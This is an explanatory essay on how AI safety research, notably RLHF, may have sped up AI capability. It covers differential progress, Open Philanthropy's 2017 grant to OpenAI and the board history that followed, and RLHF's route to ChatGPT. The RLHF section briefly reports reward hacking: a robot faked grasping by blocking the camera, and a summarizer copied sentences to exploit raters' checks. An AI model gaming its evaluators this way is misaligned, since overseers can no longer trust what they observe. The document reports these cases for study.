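# When research funded to make AI safer advances AI capability instead

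## How research meant to reduce a risk can advance the technology behind it

In 2017 the safety teams at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on people's choices between two behaviours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI. Five years later OpenAI (2022) used this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make ChatGPT.

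Cases like this raise two questions for anyone who funds, staffs or defends research as a way to reduce a risk. They are whether the work improves the technology's safety more than it increases its power, and whether the extra power would have come anyway. A donor who gives money to reduce the dangers of AI does not usually intend to fund a better chatbot. The problem is older than AI, and governments face versions of it when they maintain nuclear weapons without testing them, study pathogens to defend against them, or listen for secret nuclear tests.

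### Capability, safety and the balance between them

*Capability* means what an AI system can do, regardless of its use. General capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, includes a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its skill at making a series of decisions. They divide safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research detects hazards such as misuse or hidden functions. Alignment research aims to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Systemic safety research addresses risks from a system's surroundings, such as malicious applications.

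*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that some researchers confine the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which limits the methods that qualify. A broad definition works best for judging a program after the fact. Safety research here means research that its backers supported because they expected it to reduce a risk.

Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety property, such as how well it detects inputs unlike anything in its training data. The researcher might build model B, which has a better safety score but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which has a better safety score because it is more capable overall. B and C look equally good on a chart of safety scores alone, but C also brings a gain in general capability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a *capabilities externality*. They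 don't treat such a gain as bad in itself. A more capable model may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage, so the net effect on safety is unclear for C but not for B.

Safety and capability research can each advance the other. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, raises accuracy and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Conversely, training a model on what users prefer across tasks like summarizing and coding tends to make it more capable, because "users prefer smarter models". Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

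They advise measuring and reporting both safety and capability. A safety project should improve the balance between the two, and a more cautious researcher will try to leave general capability roughly unchanged. They show that this is possible for spotting unusual images. Ordinary image classifiers get better at this as they get more accurate, but some methods improve it without improving accuracy much.

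The idea of weighing one kind of progress against another goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that the world probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. He called his policy *differential technological development*: slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons. Bostrom was comparing whole technologies, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea to the properties of a single model. In their narrower setting, *differential progress* is progress that improves safety more than capability.

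Much depends on which technologies are classed as worth developing early. In the same passage, Bostrom included superintelligence among them, reasoning that it could help with other risks and that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. A funder who followed the 2002 paper closely could therefore have paid for capability research in good faith.

### Three routes from safety work to capability

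Safety research advances capability most directly when it produces a technique that other people can use. A method for getting a model to do what its developer intends works for any developer, whatever the intention, and is easy to copy once published. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, suggests a reason this might happen often: unsolved alignment may itself hold capability back, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system, either as a product or as an automated researcher. If so, solving part of the alignment problem also removes a limit on capability.

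Safety work can also advance AI capability by attracting investment. It can turn an impressive but awkward model into a product people will pay for, and the revenue and publicity then help to finance a larger model. In its 2023 strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that techniques such as RLHF are often economically valuable. It maintains that RLHF was still safety research, because several of the company's later safety methods would have been impossible without it.

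Research meant to reduce a risk can also advance the technology when the people and institutions doing it change purpose. A program hires researchers and gives them computers, experience and a reputation, all of which outlast the reason for the original funding. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 announcement, argued in the discussion under his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the big argument for a negative impact comes from safety-motivated people helping to train language models, not from RLHF. By Anthropic's own account, for example, members of its founding team worked out how performance improves with scale and then led the effort to train GPT-3, the large language model that came before ChatGPT.

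### Why the test is counterfactual

Safety techniques are easy to find in commercial products, but their presence there shows little about whether the safety program sped up AI capabilities, because companies use whatever methods are available. The relevant measure is *counterfactual acceleration*, which is how much sooner a capability arrived than it would have without the program. If a rival team would have published the same method a month later, the program brought the capability forward by a month at most.

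If others would soon have invented a technique anyway, inventing it first did less harm by advancing capabilities, but it also did less for safety. A critic of Christiano made this point in the discussion of his essay, recalling that people who worked on RLHF had earlier said the work would likely not happen without them. Christiano doubted that nobody else would have done it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Putting made-up numbers into it helps to show how the test works. The *capability frontier* is the most capable system a developer has built or deployed so far. The *safety range* is the most capable system the developer could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range lies above the frontier. The distance between them is called the margin here, and everything is measured in months of capability progress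 at the normal pace.

In an invented example, a safety program produces a training technique 18 months before anyone else would have. The technique makes capability progress 5% faster during those 18 months. After that, the rest of the field would have had it anyway, so the program no longer affects the pace. The frontier ends up 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 months further ahead than it would have been. If the program's head start also leaves the safety range 3 months higher than it would have been, the margin widens by 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 months, as the program's funders hoped.

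Now let the technique make capability progress 25% faster and leave the rest alone. The frontier gains 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 months, safety still gains 3, and the margin shrinks by 1.5 months. In general:

change in margin = safety gain − (speed-up × months early)

With these figures, the program breaks even at a speed-up of about 17%. The head start matters as much as the speed-up. If a rival had been only 3 months behind, even the 25% technique would have moved the frontier by no more than 0.75 months, though the safety gain would also have been smaller.

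If the frontier is 4.5 months ahead of schedule, everyone else who works on safety has 4.5 months less to prepare for each new level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* gives a more extreme example, in which development runs twice as fast and researchers can use the systems at any given level for only half as long before newer ones replace them.

### Compounding, investment and rivalry

One common objection is that a small early speedup grows into a large one. The 2023 forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that progress looks exponential for long stretches, so raising the curve early has large effects later.

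A simple growth model doesn't support this. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, a technique that multiplies C by m at one moment moves the field ahead on the same curve by a time of ln(m)/k. A sudden doubling therefore brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, one doubling time. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind concluded that the acceleration can be estimated as the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The shift is constant even without exponential growth, as long as the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached.

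It fails when a technique changes something else that sets the pace, most obviously money. The critic in Christiano's discussion guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but became more comfortable with the figure once it was clear that the critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Even so, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. The critic thought this money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does, and gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had changed the race a great deal. Both estimates are guesses by informed people, and neither person had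 a way to check them.

Rivalry also has effects that can't be measured in weeks, including on regulation. The critic worried that regulation would be much harder to achieve with Microsoft and Google both committed. Another commenter thought it could become easier, because large companies often favour rules that burden smaller competitors, and sudden breakthroughs alarm the public.

The mathematics does not refute the forum post's second argument, which is that if every safety researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations add up. Twenty programs that each advance the frontier by 0.9 months would together advance it by a year and a half. The safety gains add up too, so both have to be totaled across the whole field, not just for one project.

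### Does safety research need capable models?

People who disagree about a particular program often disagree about something more basic, namely what safety research needs in order to work at all.

Anthropic holds that much safety research needs frontier models, the most capable of their time, and gives four reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, among them debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. The company admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote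 in *The Checklist* (2024) that, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints, staying close to the frontier is perhaps the company's top priority in the period before AI transforms society.

Hendrycks and Mazeika, by contrast, see many important safety problems that researchers can work on without advancing capability. They note that these problems are neglected, while capability research is not. When a problem requires a stronger model, they think safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build one. They are also unconvinced that the people with the best motives should race ahead of everyone else. They doubt that anyone could reliably hold a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

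Christiano's experience partly supports both positions. He had expected the methods meant to follow RLHF, such as debate, to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of roughly 100. This is good evidence that some safety methods need large models. But he considered his mistake the most compelling argument against the value of his own early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller models.

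Anthropic's four reasons make a stronger case for studying frontier models than for building them. Researchers could do much of this work with access to another organization's model. The case for building depends more on how much access outsiders can get, and on Anthropic's further claim that safety research also needs an organization that can quickly put new methods into real systems.

*Against racing to AGI* complicates both camps' positions. Much safety research tests models for dangerous abilities, and the results are of little use if a developer can't stop when a test goes badly. Faster research may also favour capability even when nobody intends it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as AI takes over more of AI research, safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure.

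A third group thinks the division between safety and capability research is misleading. Anthropic uses a middle category, "alignment capabilities", for training methods that make models both better behaved and more useful. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a fund for alignment research, says that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable". It therefore proposes measuring each project and paying only for those whose link to general capability stays under a set ceiling. The blurred line also makes it easier to pass off ordinary progress as safety, a practice that Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to detect with statistics in *Safetywashing*.

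The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In his view, the main danger is the power that very advanced AI would give people, including those who want to make a plague, and developers can easily use the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones. If he is right, the 3 months of safety in the invented example is an overestimate. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better extends the safety range against accidents and loss of control, but does much less against a user who gives harmful instructions.

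## The 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI

OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab a little over a year old when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to it. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant came from its program on the risks of advanced AI. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

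### The terms

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, not only safety. Open Philanthropy knew that most of the money was likely to go toward "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research", which it described as most of OpenAI's work at the time.

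Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research, which could advance capability as easily as safety.

The grant was very large for the field. It was eight times the $3.75 million over three years that Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group devoted to AI risk, according to its October 2017 grant notice, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

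### The argument for influence

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an industry lab that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. It expected such labs to matter greatly for safety, because they could employ safety researchers, make concern about AI more respectable and shape policy if transformative AI seemed close. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in AI, so it preferred to be in a position to react rather than bet on a particular line of research.

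On this reasoning, OpenAI's capability research made it a better choice for the grant than a lab that stayed away from the frontier. The argument is coherent, but Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how much its money might speed OpenAI up, or how much harm that would do. It expected AI progress to be good for society on the whole and thought that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership, so it had no obvious reason to count acceleration as a harm.

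People worried about AI had already tried to get close to DeepMind by investing in it. Before Google bought the company in 2014, its backers included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Musk said that year that he hadn't invested for the return and just wanted to keep an eye on AI. Tallinn has described his AI investments as a way to stay close to the companies and argue for safety inside them. An investor loses that position when someone buys the company. By November 2015 Musk was proposing the name "Freemind" for the lab that became OpenAI, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) includes the email in its collection of court exhibits.

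Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Moskovitz's connection to OpenAI went back to June 2015, before the lab had a name, when Sam Altman, later its chief executive, suggested him as one of five people to govern it.

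Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties to Amodei and Christiano. It also wrote that its view of which labs were leading rested largely on what its technical advisers thought. That view turned out to be right, and Open Philanthropy had also talked to other labs and safety organizations. The ties matter more for its judgement that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned with us", because it's hard to assess people's values impartially when some of their colleagues are friends and future in-laws.

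### Endorsement and money

A month after the announcement, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy was giving up more than the $30 million. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in funding, so the grant was only 3% of what the lab expected to have. If OpenAI didn't need the money, he reasoned, it was getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried most that a newcomer deciding a year later where to give money for AI safety would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list and take that as a recommendation.

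One commenter objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed a grantmaker to give it legitimacy. Another pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money in hand, and that $30 million might be a large share of what the lab could spend. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, since the grant would then substantially scale up an organization that he thought increased the risk.

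The second commenter was right about the money. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's 2018 tax filing, as Civic Intelligence reproduces it, lists about $51.5 million in salaries and other expenses. A $10 million instalment would have covered nearly a fifth of that, and the whole grant would have covered about seven months of spending at the same rate.

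By a rough estimate, the money alone could have brought OpenAI's work forward by seven months if nobody else had provided it. Defenders of the grant think someone else would have. OpenAI already existed, and without Open Philanthropy it could have asked its founders for more of the money they had pledged or taken on investors sooner.

Events in late 2017 partly support them. Musk withheld his funding during a dispute over control, and the founder of LinkedIn covered salaries and operations instead. OpenAI could evidently find a replacement donor at short notice, but it needed one even with Open Philanthropy's money coming in.

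A critic can reply that progress doesn't rise steadily with research funding. A lab that runs out of money before its first impressive result may never persuade a company like Microsoft to invest $1 billion, as Microsoft did in 2019, and an extra year of experiments improves its chances. Defenders answer that OpenAI needed only perhaps $30 million to survive a bad year, and could have raised it by accepting whatever valuation it could get. Given who its founders were, that seems more likely.

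The endorsement may have had a larger effect than the money. People who worried about AI went to work at OpenAI in these years, and some of them worked on capability. One defender of the grant has guessed that such staff brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the effect of the $30 million was tiny by comparison. That guess is much larger than the one to four weeks that Christiano attributed to the release of ChatGPT. The defender also thought that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant, so the grant would account for only a small part of any speed-up.

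### The seat and the company around it

Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board just as the founders were coming to doubt that it could raise enough money as a nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, they realized in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work, would take billions of dollars a year, which was more than they thought donors would give. In September, according to call notes OpenAI has published, Musk said they had to work out how to become some kind of corporation that was still an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", and "not lose moral high ground".

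Musk wanted majority ownership and control of the new company. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. In March 2019, according to a timeline from OpenAI, the lab announced a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a set limit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists Karnofsky among the eight directors OpenAI named that month.

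The grant's three years ended in 2020. Karnofsky stayed on the board until autumn 2021, then resigned over a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Their relationship had helped bring Open Philanthropy and OpenAI together in 2017. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had become a director that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat. A reader of the timeline replied that the agreement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky may have nominated Toner but couldn't have forced the board to accept her, and that she had no right to choose a successor.

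Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had earlier gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They left OpenAI after the attempt failed. Karnofsky was a director when they approached the board.

Three more directors left between January and July 2023, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. On 17 November four of the six, including Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. Four votes would not have been a majority on the earlier board of nine. Toner later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview (Hetzner, 2024). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’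 OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted against him, lost their seats.

Critics of the grant cite this as evidence that the seat was worth little. But the vote needed all four directors, so someone Open Philanthropy knew well had a decisive say in who ran the leading AI company. Few grants bring that much influence. The board was weak because its authority depended on employees who could resign and a partner ready to hire them, so a director who cared about safety could win the vote and still lose control of the company.

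Investors disliked a structure in which a nonprofit board could abruptly dismiss the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of charities objected, and completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion. OpenAI says the foundation also keeps control over governance, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy found other nonprofits uneasy about how accountable the foundation would be.

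Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He had given $38 million, more than Open Philanthropy had, and had co-chaired the board. In 2016, in another of the emails Field collected, he described OpenAI as a nonprofit for developing safe AI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". At the trial ten years later, he called himself "a fool who created free funding for them to create a startup" (Michigan Public, 2026). He wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026).

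OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he couldn't have control. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had wronged the donors who funded its early work. Open Philanthropy would have had little to sue over anyway, because its published terms set no condition on OpenAI's legal form.

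### The funder's own questions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised an informal review every year and a fuller one before any renewal. The first question it listed for these reviews was whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought.

Outsiders can't say much about what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. Some people close to Open Philanthropy maintain that it led to good changes they aren't free to describe, which may be true, but outsiders can't assess it. The visible changes are hard to credit to Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy had originally disagreed with OpenAI about spreading its technology widely, and OpenAI did become warier of doing so, but Open Philanthropy says that shift came before the grant. OpenAI also did well-known alignment research in these years, but Christiano and Amodei, who led much of it, were already there when Karnofsky arrived. In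 July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to alignment, and some defenders of the grant took this as proof that it had worked. By then Karnofsky had been off the board for nearly two years, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups. It plainly was, and by May 2026 AP put the company's value at $852 billion. That growth is a success for a funder seeking influence over an important lab, but the main concern for one worried about accelerating AI. Reviewers who count it only in the grant's favour will tend to approve of a grant that backfired.

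It was also unclear how far OpenAI's leaders and Open Philanthropy still agreed about risk. The case for their partnership had relied on shared values, but around the end of the grant's term, the founders of Anthropic fell out with Altman badly enough to leave OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy planned to decide on renewal by asking whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. A lab could meet the second criterion while increasing risk, as long as its funder believed the involvement was helping the lab improve. None of the questions concerned the speed of AI progress. Open Philanthropy planned to look at the gain in safety but had no plan to measure the gain in capability that should be subtracted from it.

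Early in 2023, months before the board crisis, Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he said it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have been in its place. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in the lab's early decisions.

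He is right to separate them, but doing so weakens part of his defence. If OpenAI would have existed and found the money anyway, the grant wasn't responsible for ChatGPT, but it wasn't responsible for OpenAI's interest in safety or the precedents it set either. The case for the grant then depends on what Karnofsky changed during his four and a half years on the board, and there is very little public evidence about that.

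## Training from human feedback and the road to ChatGPT

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs a score for how well it is doing. A video game already has one. For a task like scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a suitable formula, but most people can recognize a good result. RLHF gets around this by training a second model to predict what people will like and using its predictions as the score.

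### How the method works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The agent, the system that controls the robot or plays the game, starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices. The agent then practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the score. People keep comparing new clips as the agent improves, so the reward model also learns about behaviour that didn't occur at the start.

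The reward model gives each clip a score, R, and converts two scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

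This saves a lot of human time. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, but people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, but that flip was less elegant.

With a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips. The training score also includes a penalty:

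training score = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The fraction compares how likely the model in training (π) is to give that answer with how likely the original model (ρ) was to give it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards strange text that scores well only because the reward model wasn't trained to score anything like it.

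### The safety case in 2017

OpenAI's stated reason for the work was that people are bad at writing down goals. A simple stand-in for a complicated goal, or a slightly wrong one, can lead to dangerous behaviour. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the same project, added that a person who gives feedback throughout training can spot bad behaviour and correct it.

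Christiano also had a longer-term plan. He expected human judgement alone to fail eventually, because people can't reliably evaluate work they don't understand. The remedies that interested him used AI systems to help the judge. One was debate. In another, amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. All of these schemes train a model on slow, expensive judgements, and most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought even the simplest version was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would start on the harder problems.

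One of those problems appeared in the first experiments, where two agents found behaviour that scored well without doing what anyone wanted. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth. In the game Pong, when people stopped giving feedback early, an agent learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point.

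### From games to a product

Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the models of the time were too weak to give promising results. His colleague Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team to work on language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued that people express complicated values in words, so learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning safe for real tasks. They trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to continue stories in a chosen style. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

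The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The paid raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to exploit this habit.

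The next team, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), worked more closely with its raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared models of different sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries. At the largest size the team trained with feedback, about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation came from RLHF's longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues said they developed their methods partly because they feared that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They also published nearly 65,000 comparisons for other researchers to use.

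OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to the general requests that customers sent to GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then ranked the model's own answers to train a reward model, which was used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

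The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They also wanted a low *alignment tax*, which is the performance a model loses when developers make it behave better, because companies may not adopt a method that makes their products worse. A low alignment tax is a sensible aim for safety research, but a safety method that costs little and pleases customers also helps companies sell more AI.

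InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the information it was given, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased. When asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did, because the team had prioritized helpfulness in training and left refusals for later.

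It's less clear that RLHF enabled the model to do new things. Scores on several standard tests fell, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by rewording a request. Experts could already use some of those abilities, but most customers couldn't.

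OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked the model's replies. The underlying model had finished its main training early that year. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, later said that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than the models developers had been able to use for almost a year. But it was free, and anyone could talk to it. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

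### Pricing the acceleration

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of AI investment. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

He reached the $10 billion by a chain of guesses. He started from his estimate of $200 billion to $500 billion a year in total AI investment, supposed that this varied by about half depending on the market and new products, and attributed half of that variation to products. That came to $50 billion to $125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8% to 20%. He thought the most successful AI product of recent years could easily account for that share.

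Christiano objected that if every event of this size received so much credit, the total would far exceed the actual changes in AI investment. GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI also mattered. He then noticed, in Habryka's favour, that independent effects partly cancel out. If 100 events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the total typically moves by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Habryka's figure therefore isn't absurd, though his chain of guesses is weak evidence for it.

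They also disagreed about how much extra investment would speed up advanced AI. Christiano thought that an extra 2–5% of investment would bring it forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. His estimate of one to four weeks for the release as a whole also included its other effects. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he assumed that each extra dollar would advance general AI three to five times as much as a typical dollar of AI spending.

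These estimates are for releasing ChatGPT, not for inventing RLHF. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share is four to eight weeks on Habryka's figures and half a week to two weeks on Christiano's. Christiano would have given it less than half, because he thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training a model to imitate good conversations, without reinforcement learning.

He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. Even if he was right, the estimate covers only his own work, not everything that RLHF made possible.

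Christiano also doubted that the delay would have been worth much. He argued that ChatGPT caused a stir because the public had badly underestimated language models, and that the release of GPT-4 would have corrected the mistake if ChatGPT hadn't. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the public's surprise forward by at most about that much, and the arrival of advanced AI by less. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, and most people used it through ChatGPT, so his argument only limits the effect of launching ChatGPT early and doesn't limit the effect of RLHF.

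### Would imitation have been enough?

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-3 in 2022 that allow a rough comparison of training methods. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and model answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out two days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two models. Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in that model doing well.

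Given four worked examples in the request, the older model correctly identified the reviewer's attitude in 91.6% of 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the newer model in 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model was more than 30% more accurate than the older one. It was also much better at rhyme, but wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, against the older model's 23. These results support Christiano's view for expert users, who can supply examples, and Habryka's for the general public, who mostly just type a question.

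The comparison is inconclusive because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. OpenAI also used human ratings to select the answers the older model imitated, so the comparison can at most isolate the value of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback as a whole.

Ouyang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison when they tested InstructGPT against a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate the contractors' answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time, an advantage large enough to be difficult to reconcile with the claim that imitation works nearly as well. Christiano could reply that a company set on making a chatbot would have collected far more than the roughly 13,000 prompts used for the imitation stage.

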